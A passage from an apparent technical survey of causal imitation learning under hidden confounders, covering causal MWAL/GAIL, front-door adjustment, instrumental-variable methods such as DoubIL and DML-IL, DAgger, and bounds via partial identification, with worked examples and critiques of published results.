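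The policy that sets X₁ to the opposite of Z₁ and X₂ to 0 earns 1 exactly when A is 0, so its true value is 0.20. The formula gives 0.53 because it uses cases in which the expert chose X₂ = 0, and A was 0 in 69 percent of those cases, compared with 20 percent overall. A planner that relied on the formula would prefer this policy to the expert's and lose more than half the reward.

A cleverer formula wouldn't help, because with this diagram the values of policies that use Z₁ for X₁ aren't identifiable, even from recordings that include the reward. With the minimal scope, the formula is correct:

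E[Y | do(π)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, z₂] π₁(x₁) P(z₂ | x₁) π₂(x₂ | z₂)

In the test model, X₁ doesn't affect Z₂, so P(z₂ | x₁) is just P(z₂).

### Causal MWAL

Causal MWAL assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x\*, z\*) = w·φ(x\*, z\*), with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The game matrix again has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy in the scope:

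G(i, j) = Σ φᵢ(x\*, z\*) ( ρ_πⱼ(x\*, z\*) − P(x\*, z\*) )

To run MWAL on this matrix, the learner first finds a suitable scope from the diagram and derives the formula for ρ_π. In each round, it then looks for the best policy within that scope and uses ρ_π to compute the policy's feature totals. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. MWAL's regret argument still holds because it depends only on the game matrix. The original guarantee for the number of demonstrations no longer applies, because Syed and Schapire's learner had the transition probabilities, while this one has to estimate P(zᵢ | earlier x\* and z\*) from the same demonstrations. The planning step also differs slightly from the usual one, since each action has its own rule and inputs.

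Ruan and colleagues' pseudocode reverses the sign of the margin but keeps Syed and Schapire's weight update, so the weights grow fastest on features where the learner is already ahead of the expert. In the earlier MWAL example, the printed update would move the weights to (0.506, 0.494) instead of (0.494, 0.506), toward the feature that needs less attention. This looks like a slip in the write-up and doesn't affect the theorems, but implementations should use the update with the margin's original sign, as in Syed and Schapire's paper.

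In the original MWAL game, the value is never negative. When the data are confounded, it may be negative, because the expert may know things that no available policy can use. If the scope satisfies the sequential criterion, the value is again never negative, because the learner can always get a margin of 0 by cloning.

### Causal GAIL

Causal GAIL drops the feature list and lets r be any function of x\* and z\*, with a penalty like Ho and Ermon's. The discriminator compares the expert's recorded values of x\* and z\* with samples of ρ_π, so in the two-step example its inputs include X₁, Z₂ and X₂ but not Z₁.

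The discriminator's input leaves out Z₁. More information usually gives a sharper comparison, but including Z₁ would reward the learner for reproducing associations that came from the hidden coins.

If r is unrestricted, the adversary can always choose a constant reward, which gives every policy the same return as the expert. The game value then can't exceed 0, so the learner has no guaranteed gain over cloning. Ruan and colleagues state in their FAQ that, without knowledge of the reward, causal IRL generally coincides with causal behavior cloning. Causal IRL also takes more resources to train, and *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* describes causal GAIL as unstable and sample-inefficient on long control tasks.

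For the policy to outperform the expert, the designer has to supply knowledge about the reward. Ruan and colleagues do this with reward augmentation, which adds a term to the objective that pushes the policy toward outcomes the designer believes are good.

### A taxi ride through the front door

Sometimes no choice of inputs satisfies the backdoor criterion. Suppose a taxi driver hurries (X = 1) with regular customers and drives slowly with strangers. Hurrying makes a rough ride (Z = 1) more likely. The passenger's rating Y may depend on how rough the ride was and on whether the passenger is a regular, but speed affects it only through the ride. The recordings show X and Z, and leave out the rating and who the passenger was. The diagram is

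X → Z → Y,  X ↔ Y

This is the front-door diagram. The two-headed arrow is a backdoor path that no observation can block, so by the theorem of Zhang and colleagues the diagram alone can't guarantee a match. But if the recordings included the rating, the front-door formula from the previous section would give the value of any policy:

E[Y | do(π)] = Σₓ,𝓏 E[Y | x, z] P(x) Σₓ′ P(z | x′) π(x′)

The action appears twice. The learner's own choice x′ determines how rough the ride is likely to be. The other symbol, x, is what the driver would have done with this passenger, and it serves as evidence of who the passenger is. The learner's choice has no influence on that. The corrected occupancy measure is therefore

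ρ_π(x, z) = P(x) Σₓ′ P(z | x′) π(x′)

whereas a method that ignored the confounding would use π(x) P(z | x).

Suppose half the passengers are regulars, so P(X = 1) = 0.5, and the ride is rough 80 percent of the time when the driver hurries and 20 percent otherwise. The table gives the averages of x and z, treated as two features.

| Policy and calculation | Average of x | Average of z |
|---|---|---|
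| Expert, from the recordings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always hurry, uncorrected | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always hurry, corrected | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Never hurry, uncorrected | 0 | 0.2 |
| Never hurry, corrected | 0.5 | 0.2 |

First suppose that regulars always give a rating of 1 and strangers a rating of 0, whatever the ride was like. High ratings and hurrying then always occur together in the recordings. The uncorrected calculation gives an average rating of 1 for always hurrying, up from 0.5. The corrected calculation leaves the average at 0.5, which is right because driving faster doesn't turn strangers into regulars.

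Now suppose that half the rating comes from the passenger being a regular and half from a smooth ride. The designer doesn't know these weights but knows that x and 1 − z are both good signs. Under uncorrected MWAL, hurrying appears to gain 0.5 on the first feature and lose 0.3 on the second, and driving slowly appears to do the opposite. The only way to avoid falling behind the expert on either feature is to hurry at random half the time, which earns 0.5, the same as the expert. Causal MWAL accounts for the fact that no action changes the first feature, so its policy is never to hurry, which earns 0.65. The extra 0.15 comes from the algorithm keeping some weight on every feature. It isn't guaranteed, since the adversary can put all the weight on x, and the game value is 0 in both cases.

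Finally, suppose regulars enjoy a wild ride and strangers prefer a smooth one, so the rating is 1 when Z matches the passenger's type and 0 otherwise. The driver earns 0.8, but every policy available to the learner earns 0.5 because the learner can't tell regulars from strangers. As in the previous section's coin problem, which has the same diagram, a correct formula doesn't help the learner match the expert.

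These cases differ in whether the hidden cause and the ride contribute separately to the reward or interact. Under ρ_π, x and z are always independent, but in the recordings they are dependent whenever the action affects the ride. No policy can then match the full recorded distribution, and a causal GAIL discriminator with an unrestricted choice of rewards can always find a difference. A clone still matches the two averages separately, which is enough if the reward is a sum of one part that depends on x and another that depends on z. The designer has to know that the reward has this form, because the recordings can't show it.

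### Confounded components

The front-door formula is one case of a general method that relies on dividing the diagram into confounded components. A confounded component is a group of variables that two-headed arrows connect, directly or through a chain. Ruan and colleagues take the idea from *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects* (Tian and Pearl, 2002). The taxi diagram has two components, {X, Y} and {Z}.

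The recorded distribution, extended to include the reward, splits into one factor per component:

P(x, z, y) = P(z | x) × [ P(x) P(y | x, z) ]

The first factor describes how the ride responds to the driver, and the second contains everything that involves the passenger's type. To evaluate a policy, we put the learner's action x′ into the first factor and sum the second over x, which gives the front-door formula again.

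The same calculation works for longer diagrams. We draw the diagram with the learner in control, keep the variables that affect the reward, and try to compute the factor for each of their components from the recorded distribution. If this succeeds for every policy in a scope, the scope is identifiable. Tian (2008) showed in *Identifying dynamic sequential plans* that identifying the effects of sequential policies reduces to identifying ordinary causal effects. Complete algorithms exist for that problem, so when one fails, no formula can compute the effect from the recorded distribution.

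An apprentice needs something more because its recordings don't contain Y. Ruan and colleagues proved that whenever a scope is identifiable, the reward enters the formula only through the averages E[Y | x\*, z\*], and everything else in the formula can be computed from P(O) and the policy. This holds because the reward comes last and belongs to a single component, so the other factors don't involve it. The variables in x\* and z\* are the recorded members of the reward's component, along with anything that directly affects a member. That is why x appears in the taxi game even though hurrying has no direct effect on the rating.

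### Searching for a usable scope

With n possible input variables there can be 2ⁿ or more scopes to consider. Ruan and colleagues' search procedure, ListIdScope, takes advantage of the fact that removing inputs from an identifiable scope always leaves an identifiable one. It keeps a list of inputs that are definitely in, and another of inputs that are still allowed:

1. If the scope with all the allowed inputs is identifiable, output it. Every smaller scope is then identifiable too, so there is no need to look further.
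2. If the scope with only the definite inputs isn't identifiable, give up on this branch.
3. Otherwise pick an undecided variable and continue in two branches, one that makes it definite and one that removes it.

In the two-step example, the possible inputs are Z₁, X₁ and Z₂. The search has to branch because the scope is identifiable with none of them but not with all of them. If the search makes Z₁ a definite input, the chain of hidden causes makes the scope unidentifiable. If it removes Z₁, the search ends with an identifiable scope in which X₁ has no inputs and X₂ uses both X₁ and Z₂.

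This scope is larger than the minimal one, which lets X₂ use only Z₂. Minimality guarantees a correct formula, but some non-minimal scopes also have one. The extra input can be useful, for instance when the two actions must differ and the first is random.

The search makes each variable an input either to every action that can use it or to none. Ruan and colleagues proved that, even with this restriction, for any policy with an identifiable scope, some policy within one of the listed scopes has the same expected reward. The time between listing one scope and the next grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram, although the number of listed scopes can still be exponential.

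The procedure lists scopes whose policies the learner can evaluate, but it doesn't determine whether any of those policies is as good as the expert's. To check this, the learner has to solve the game for each scope, using any available information about the reward, and confirm that v* isn't negative. In the taxi example with an unrestricted reward, the check would fail.

### Eight tests

Ruan and colleagues tested the approach on four main problems and four variations. They compared it with a clone and a standard IRL method, which both use every available observation. They also compared it with causal cloning, which copies the expert from inputs that satisfy the sequential criterion. In the front-door tests no such inputs exist, so causal cloning falls back on ordinary cloning. The table gives the average reward over 100 repetitions, rounded to two decimals.

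| Test | Cloning | Standard IRL | Causal cloning | Causal IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Highway, with reward knowledge | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Front-door with digit images | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Infinite horizon | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Front-door, nonlinear reward | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
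| Two-step model, linear reward | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Front-door, linear reward | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Highway, no reward knowledge | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The two-step model is the one with four coins. Causal IRL's 0.80 is the most any policy with its inputs can earn, since the learner has no information about coin C. The clone's score is harder to understand, because under the published equations a clone that used every observation and reproduced the expert's probabilities exactly would earn about 0.44. The loss from the misleading input would be about 0.01 instead of 0.21.

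The highway tests again combine the German drone recordings with an artificial reward, and the learner chooses its own speed. The reward averages 0.62 if the car is at least 0.4 slower than the one in front, in the data's units, and 0.38 otherwise. A recorded signal from the surrounding traffic is a collider like the one in the previous section's coin example, and the causal methods ignore it. Ruan and colleagues also ran a standard causal discovery method on the traffic data, and the result supported one assumption in their diagram, that the front car's speed is independent of the follower's past accelerations.

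The digit test uses the taxi diagram with Z replaced by a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1. The reward is 0.25U + 0.75Z, where U is hidden. Causal MWAL gets 0.75, close to the maximum of 0.79, which a learner reaches by always taking the action more likely to produce a 1.

The infinite-horizon test simulates one car following another. Hidden road conditions affect both the current state and the reward, and the driver's acceleration depends partly on the previous acceleration. The current state is then a collider on the path

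Xᵢ ← Xᵢ₋₁ → Zᵢ ↔ Yᵢ

so a learner that uses only the current state opens this path. The causal methods also use the previous state and action. Ruan and colleagues assume that the process has no longer memory than that, which lets them solve the same small problem at every step.

The causal methods have higher average rewards in this test, but the averages are too uncertain to establish a ranking. The paper reports 0.435 ± 7.160 for cloning, 0.457 ± 3.718 for standard IRL, 0.669 ± 1.789 for causal cloning and 0.868 ± 0.327 for causal IRL, without defining the ± values. If they are standard deviations over the 100 repetitions, the standard error for cloning is about 0.7, which is larger than the gap between any two methods' averages. The much smaller spread for causal IRL may be a real advantage, since a collision ends the episode with a penalty.

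### Does the learner really beat the expert?

Causal IRL scores above the expert in every row, and by more than 0.01 in all but the last. The two highway tests show that the gain comes from information about the reward. They use the same traffic data, reward and inputs, and differ only in whether the learner has any of this information. It scores 0.62 with the information and 0.49 without it, and the lower score is indistinguishable from the expert's 0.48 given a spread of 0.05.

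The knowledge also has to be correct, and several of the published descriptions don't pass this test:

- In the two-step model, the learner supposedly exploits the fact that the expected reward is monotone in both actions, and the extra term pushes both actions up. But the reward depends on whether the actions differ. It averages 0.8 if they do and 0.2 if both are 1, so the push would lead to the worst result.
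- On the highway, the extra term encourages higher speed. The expected reward is monotone in speed, as the paper says, but it falls as speed rises.
- In the front-door test with a nonlinear reward, the paper again assumes that the expected reward is monotone in x and z. By its equations, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the expected reward from 0.88 to 0.56 when z is 0, and raises it from 0.13 to 0.44 when z is 1.

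A learner that followed these descriptions literally couldn't have earned 0.80 or 0.62 in the first two tests, so the code presumably did something else. The results show that good policies exist within the chosen scopes and a learner with suitable guidance can find them. They are weak evidence about how well the method works with the knowledge a designer would have in practice.

The causal correction does not protect against a wrong assumption about the sign of a reward weight. Suppose the taxi's passengers like a rough ride, so the rating gives half its weight to the passenger being a regular and half to roughness, but the designer still believes that smooth rides are better. Causal MWAL still never hurries, and now scores 0.35 compared with the driver's 0.5. Uncorrected MWAL would choose at random whether to hurry and match the driver's score.

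Two of the front-door tests, the digit test and the linear test, have a different problem in that they aren't confounded. The expert's action is statistically independent of the hidden cause, so the uncorrected occupancy measure gives the right value for every policy. Confounding therefore can't explain why standard IRL scored only 0.37 and 0.50, close to or equal to what the worse of the two actions earns. Some other difference between the implementations must be responsible, perhaps in the features or in what the learners knew about the reward. The nonlinear front-door test is confounded, and causal IRL beat the expert by 0.03 on it.

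The cleanest remaining test is the two-step model with a linear reward, because it is confounded and its reward has the form and signs that causal MWAL assumes. Cloning on all the inputs earns 0.70, causal cloning matches the expert's 0.75, and causal MWAL earns 0.98 out of 1. The expected reward in this model is a weighted sum of the two actions with positive weights. If the features are the actions, as the description suggests, a designer who knows the signs already knows that the best policy is to play 1 both times. The version of MWAL that needs no expert would have found the same policy.

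## Can past observations or interaction make up for the missing variables?

The causal versions of MWAL and GAIL need a diagram of everything that might matter, which few people could draw with confidence for a long drive. Some methods replace the diagram with an assumption about time. If hidden noise fades, the learner can use observations from before it began to separate the expert's rule from the noise. If a hidden circumstance stays the same for a whole episode, the learner can work it out from the results of its own actions, though it usually needs an expert to ask or an environment to practice in.

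### What an instrument does

Suppose an expert's rule is to set the action equal to the state, and hidden noise u affects both:

s = z + u,  a = s + u

Here z is everything else that moves the state. It is independent of u, and the two have the same variance and an average of zero. Behavior cloning fits the line that best predicts a from s, which has the slope

E[sa]/E[s²] = 1 + E[su]/E[s²] = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5

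The clone overreacts because a high s usually comes with a high u, which raises the action too. If the recordings include z, the learner can instead compute

E[za]/E[zs] = 1

which is the expert's true rule. Changes in z move the state without moving the noise, so any change in the action that goes with them must be the expert's response. Economists call z an instrument and often do the calculation in two stages, predicting s from z and then fitting a to the predictions.

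An instrument has to meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the hidden noise.
- It shifts the input, here the state.
- It affects the outcome, here the action, only through that input.

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives an example from airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so higher prices appear to increase sales in the records. Fuel costs also affect prices, but they are unrelated to demand for travel and affect sales only through price, so they can serve as an instrument.

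A slightly contaminated instrument gives a slope of 1 + E[zu]/E[zs]. If E[zu] is 0.05 and E[zs] is 1, the error is 0.05. But if the instrument has only a weak effect on the state, with E[zs] at 0.1, the same contamination gives an error of 0.5, as large as the error from cloning.

### Earlier states as instruments

Demonstrations rarely come with something like a fuel price. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, used the recorded past instead. One of their examples is a quadcopter pilot trying to fly straight in the wind. A learner that copies the recorded swerves will add them to the swerves that the wind causes when the learner flies. It should recover the pilot's intended rule, π_E, from recordings of the form

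aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

Each gust disturbs two actions in a row. The gust uₜ₋₁ changes the previous action, which carries the craft to the state sₜ, and it also changes the current action. This ties sₜ to aₜ in a way that has nothing to do with the pilot. The earlier state sₜ₋₁ came before that gust, so it is independent of it. It also helps determine sₜ, and it affects aₜ only through sₜ if the pilot reacts only to the current position. The correct policy therefore satisfies

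E[ aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁ ] = 0

In the linear example, z represents the earlier state. A policy with slope b has an average error of (1 − b)z, which is zero for every z only if b = 1. Swamy and colleagues note that because the noise is added to the action, they can recover the rule even where the graphical conditions of Zhang, Kumor and colleagues fail.

They give two algorithms for nonlinear policies. DoubIL uses a simulator:

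1. Clone the expert in the usual way, noise included.
2. From each recorded state, use the clone and the simulator to generate several possible next states.
3. Fit a policy whose average action over those simulated states matches the action that came next in the recording.

The simulated states contain fresh noise, unrelated to the noise in the recorded action. The averaging in step 3 is essential, but the published pseudocode omits it and fits the recorded action to individual simulated states. In the linear example, this would give a slope of 0.5, because half the variation in those states is noise. The implementation notes in the appendix describe the averaged version, which gives a slope of 1.

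ResiduIL needs no simulator. It is a game in which an adversary f tries to predict the learner's error from the previous state:

min over π of max over f of E[ 2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)² ]

The adversary's best reply is the average error given sₜ₋₁, so the payoff is zero only if the learner satisfies the condition above.

Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, adding normally distributed noise that carried over from one step to the next. Both recovered the expert's rule better than cloning did, and on the robots they nearly matched the expert's performance with enough data. The tests used four runs per method and noise of exactly the form the algorithms assume.

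Comparing the cloned policy with the instrument-based one can also reveal confounding. If the instrument is valid and data are plentiful, the clone's action minus the instrument-based action equals E[u | s], the average noise in that state. In the linear example this difference is 0.5s, so the noise biases the clone most when s is far from zero.

### When the noise lasts longer

If a gust disturbs three actions in a row, it also affects sₜ₋₁, so the learner has to use sₜ₋₂ as the instrument instead. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, made the noise last this long and found that DoubIL and ResiduIL performed significantly worse.

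Instruments from further back give less precise estimates, because an old state is only weakly correlated with the current one, which leaves little usable variation in sₜ. Suppose the state is a single number whose correlation with its value one step earlier is 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The correlation is then 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.12 after 20. Getting the same precision from an instrument 20 steps back takes about 55 times as much data as from one a single step back.

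Swamy and colleagues' guarantee includes this cost. If the learner satisfies the condition up to an error ε, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ c κ ε T²

where J is total reward over T steps, c depends on the noise distribution, and κ is the largest possible ratio between the policy's real error and the error visible through the instrument. In the example with correlations, κ is 1.1 for one step, 2.9 for 10 and 8.2 for 20. The bound also assumes that the learner will face the same noise as the expert did. On a calmer day it might fly straighter than the pilot, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

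Zeng and colleagues proposed a method that uses the data to decide how far back to look for an instrument. For each earlier state, starting with the most recent, the method fits a policy using that state as the instrument and accepts it if a test finds that the leftover error is independent of it. The test can't work when everything is linear and all the noise is normally distributed. Fitting the policy makes the error uncorrelated with the instrument even if the instrument is invalid, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. With other distributions, an invalid instrument leaves a dependence that the test can detect.

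### Noise together with private knowledge

An expert may also know something that the recordings omit. This breaks the simple past-state instrument if the knowledge stays relevant for a while. Seasonal demand, for example, influences an airline's earlier states and also today's price, and not only through today's recorded state. Shao and colleagues handle such knowledge and noise at once. They assume that

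aₜ = π_E(sₜ, cₜ) + uₜ

where cₜ is what only the expert sees and uₜ is noise that averages zero. The noise has a horizon k, which means that its value now is independent of its value k or more steps ago.

The learner can't know cₜ, but it has the history hₜ, which contains every recorded state and action up to sₜ. The best it can aim for, measured by squared error, is the expert's average intended action given that history:

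π_h(hₜ) = E[ π_E(sₜ, cₜ) | hₜ ]

A clone that reads the history learns something else, because the history also contains clues about the noise:

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π_h(hₜ) + E[uₜ | hₜ]

Now average both sides over everything that might have happened in the last k steps, given only the older history hₜ₋ₖ:

E[aₜ | hₜ₋ₖ] = E[π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] + E[uₜ | hₜ₋ₖ]

The last term is zero because the current noise is independent of anything that old. What remains is

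E[ aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ ] = 0

This is Swamy and colleagues' condition with the older history as the instrument and a policy that reads the recent history too.

Shao and colleagues' algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model that takes hₜ₋ₖ and generates possible continuations up to time t. It then trains the policy on these continuations to match the expert's actions. As with DoubIL, the learner has to average over continuations before comparing its actions with the expert's. The paper's text defines the error this way, but its pseudocode compares one generated action with one generated history at a time. In the linear example, that would give a slope of 1.5 if the model generated each action and history together and 0.5 if it generated them separately. A refined version trains the generating model and the policy on different parts of the data, which under standard conditions makes the estimation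 error shrink as 1/√N with N samples.

In the ticket market, the hidden demand drifts over about 30 steps. Operating costs disturb the price with a standard deviation of 1, while the expert's intended action lies between −1 and 1. Of the methods tested, DML-IL earned the highest reward in this market and on three simulated robots. ResiduIL did better than cloning but worse than DML-IL because it doesn't account for what the expert knew. By k = 20, ResiduIL's results in the ticket market were close to DML-IL's, since history that old contains little information about current demand.

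Shao and colleagues also tested what happens if the designer underestimates the horizon. The true horizon in the table is 10. A reward of 0 matches a random policy, and a reward of 1 matches an expert without noise. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Horizon given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 (0.18) | 0.62 (0.04) |
| 8 | 0.72 (0.17) | 0.55 (0.03) |
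| 6 | 0.69 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.07) |
| 5 | 0.35 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.08) |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.16) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| 1 | 0.09 (0.31) | 0.07 (0.12) |

Overestimating the horizon keeps the instrument valid and only weakens it, so a designer who is unsure should choose a longer one. But the designer generally can't confirm the choice from the data. The results also depend on the solver. When Shao and colleagues replaced their solver with two other instrument-based methods, only one did well in the ticket market and neither learned a good policy for the Ant robot.

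Their bound on the imitation gap is

J(π_E) − J(π̂_h) ≤ T²(c ε ν + 2δ)

Here ε is the error in the condition, and ν, like κ, measures how weak the instrument is. They proved that ν can only grow with k. The new term, δ, measures how much the history leaves unknown about cₜ. The bound is informative only if δ is tiny. With 500 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1,000, and the bound already allows a gap that large when δ is 0.002.

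The noise must also affect the action additively. This is plausible for wind or monetary costs, but Shao and colleagues say their method doesn't suit much of healthcare, where hidden factors typically act nonlinearly.

DML-IL does not address the self-delusion problem that Ortega and colleagues described. Its target policy, π_h, uses the expert's past actions as evidence of what the expert knew, but when the learner acts, the history contains its own actions instead. This may have done little harm in the robot tests, where Shao and colleagues scaled the recorded positions in a way that revealed the hidden target speed.

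### A hidden context that stays put

A learner with memory can infer a hidden context that stays the same for a whole episode, unless training only on recorded demonstrations has taught it to treat its own actions as evidence about that context, as in the earlier slot-machine example.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* shows how a small drop in the accuracy of feedback can make the learner fail. Its expert usually plays the one correct machine out of five, and after each play a signal, which is sometimes false, indicates whether the machine was correct. Suppose the expert is right 90 percent of the time and plays each wrong machine 2.5 percent of the time. A learner that treats its own plays as the expert's multiplies the odds that a wrong machine is correct by 36 each time it plays that machine. If the signal is right 95 percent of the time, the signal typically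 divides those odds by only about 14, so the learner becomes increasingly certain of its mistake. At 99 percent, the signal divides them by about 90, and the learner corrects itself.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* tested many such combinations for 2,000 steps each. Where the offline learner failed, it kept repeating its first choice and was right only one time in five. A learner that did not treat its own choices as evidence matched the expert wherever the signal was at all informative.

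Networks trained on data do the same. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a clone with a memory on unlimited recordings of Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine expert. Its choices closely matched those given by the calculation that includes the mistaken evidence. They also found that the harm depends on which source of evidence is stronger, so it is small when the expert is erratic and the environment predictable, and large when the expert is consistent and the environment noisy.

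### Asking the expert

Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding errors also works here. It is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and both *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) and *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) describe its loop:

1. Clone the expert from the demonstrations.
2. Run the learner, perhaps letting the expert take some of the actions in early rounds for safety.
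3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new learner on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

In the new data, the learner chose the past actions and only the labels come from someone who knows the context, so the past actions predict the labels only through their results. In Ortega and colleagues' example, if the learner first plays machine 3 and loses, the expert would label that machine as the next choice about 14 percent of the time, while a clone trained on recordings would play it again 27 percent of the time. DAgger keeps the original demonstrations in its data, so some of the bias can remain until the learner's own histories outnumber them.

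*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* also proves bounds on the average gap per step over very long episodes. For a learner that queries the expert, the gap is at most the error that remains in the long run, multiplied by a factor that reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake. A learner that matches rewards, as GAIL does, has a similar bound without that factor. Neither bound depends on early mistakes. The bound for an offline clone adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones, when the learner can't yet know the context.

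An example shows why a sum is so much worse. Suppose a clone walking along a cliff path slips with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, and so on. Its error rate approaches zero, but its chance of still being on the path after 99 steps is 1 in 100. The better bounds hold only if the history eventually reveals the context and mistakes made before then are recoverable.

The paper's robot tests are weaker evidence than its theory. In one, a simulated cheetah had to run at a hidden target speed, and the learner saw only whether it was too fast or too slow. In the other, an ant's target speed stayed hidden for the first 200 steps. Giving a clone the last five steps of history lowered its reward on both tasks. History didn't lower DAgger's reward, and it eventually helped DAgger predict the expert's actions better. But the cheetah clone trained on only 25 trajectories, while DAgger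 collected 180 more. Vuorio and colleagues repeated the cheetah task with ample data and found no gap between cloning and DAgger. They suspect the original gap came from the small dataset, not from confounding. A gap appeared once they made the speed signal random 20 percent of the time, as we'd expect if a noisier signal leaves the clone relying on past actions.

A human expert may not have the time or patience to label thousands of situations. In robotics, the expert is often a program that engineers trained in simulation with access to the hidden state, and it can label them with almost no effort. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reviews this approach and cites controlled comparisons in which it learned faster than reinforcement learning that lacked the hidden information.

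Even an expert who never tires of labeling actions may teach exploration poorly. Suppose a note on the table says which of two boxes holds the prize. An expert who already knows has no need to read the note and never labels "read the note" as the right action, so the learner keeps guessing. Several comparison methods in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) combine imitation with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning requires rewards, which an apprentice doesn't have.

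### Practicing instead of asking

Vuorio and colleagues' own method doesn't question the expert, but it does need an environment to practice in:

1. Run the learner's current policy in episodes with different hidden contexts.
2. Train one network to infer the context from the trajectory so far, and another to predict the next state from that inference.
3. Apply the first network to the expert's recordings and clone the expert's actions given the state and the inferred context.
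4. In use, update the inference after every step and act on it.

The learner doesn't observe the true context while it practices, so its actions give no information about the context beyond what it has already observed. The inference network can improve its predictions only by learning how each context changes the results of actions.

Vuorio and colleagues tested this on three control tasks with noisy observations or actions. In the lunar lander task, the left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. The hidden variable was the target speed in the cheetah task and the goal's location in the ant task. A clone with a memory did much worse than one that was told the context. DAgger came close to the informed clone on all three tasks, and the new method matched DAgger on two and came near it on the third. On the ant task, the learner may set off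 in the wrong direction before it has seen enough, and DAgger's extra labels teach it to recover.

GAIL also learns by interacting with the environment, and in theory a version with memory can overcome a hidden context. In these tests it beat the ordinary clone on the lunar lander but did worse on the other two tasks, even with four times as much interaction data per update as the other methods. It also failed on the slot machines. The expert there chooses partly at random, while a deterministic policy can always maximize the reward GAIL learns.

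*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* describes interaction as necessary to prevent this kind of failure. Vuorio and colleagues found an exception, which partly answers the question that Ortega and colleagues left open about learning from recordings alone. If the expert takes every action in every state infinitely often in each demonstration, the learner can use each one to estimate both how the environment responds and how the expert acts. It then gives more weight to demonstrations whose environment responds like its own, leaving the expert's action probabilities out of the comparison. The slot-machine expert comes close to meeting this condition because it plays each machine at least some of the time. An expert who always opens the right box does not meet it, because the demonstrations never show what happens when someone opens the wrong one.

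### Which assumption is likely to fail?

| Method | Access needed besides recordings | What has to hold | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubIL and ResiduIL | A simulator for DoubIL, none for ResiduIL | Noise adds to the action and soon fades, and the expert uses only the recorded state | Wind that blows for the whole flight |
| DML-IL | None | Noise adds to the action and soon fades, and the history reveals what the expert knew | Worn brakes that scale the driver's braking up or down |
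| DAgger with history | An expert who can label any situation | The history reveals the context in time to recover from mistakes | A wrong first turn that can't be undone |
| Vuorio and colleagues' method | An environment to practice in | The context stays fixed and changes what the learner observes | A passenger's taste that affects only the reward |

A designer knows whether an expert or a simulator is available, but usually has to judge from the task how long the noise lasts. A driver's distraction, for example, could last for seconds or for the whole trip. Persistent noise matters less if the designer can question the expert, because the expert's answers give the intended action without the noise.

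Asking the expert questions doesn't help when the missing variable is gone before the learner can infer it. In the horn example, even if the driver labeled every situation correctly, the learner would still have only the traffic as evidence.

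## What can be guaranteed when the data cannot settle the question?

If nothing reveals the hidden variable, the recordings usually fit several causal models that imply different rewards for the same policy. The learner can still work out the range of rewards across those models, which statisticians call partial identification. If the bottom of a policy's range is at least as high as the expert's reward, the policy will do at least as well as the expert whichever of those models is right.

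### A single decision, bounded by hand

In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver decides whether to accelerate after seeing the tail light of the car in front, but an aerial film doesn't show the tail light. Suppose the driver accelerates 70 percent of the time and, for now, that the recordings include a reward of 1 when things go well and 0 when they don't. If the reward averages 0.9 when the driver accelerates and 0.8 otherwise, the driver's overall average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

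A learner that always accelerates does what the driver did in 70 percent of situations, and earns 0.9 on average in those. In the other 30 percent the driver held back, perhaps for a good reason, and the recordings don't show what accelerating would have led to. The average there could be anything from 0 to 1, so

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 ≤ E[Y | do(accelerate)] ≤ 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1

The interval runs from 0.63 to 0.93. For a learner that never accelerates, it runs from 0.24 to 0.94. The width of each interval is the share of situations in which the driver acted differently from the learner, and more footage won't reduce it.

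In one model that fits the film, the reward is 0 whenever the learner departs from what the driver would have done, which puts both policies at the bottom of their intervals. In another, there is no confounding, and always accelerating earns 0.9, more than the driver's 0.87. Since the first model might be true, the learner can't guarantee that it will match the driver. The most it can guarantee is 0.63, by always accelerating. A clone that accelerates 70 percent of the time is a less cautious choice, because it guarantees only 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.51.

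### Bounds for a whole decision process

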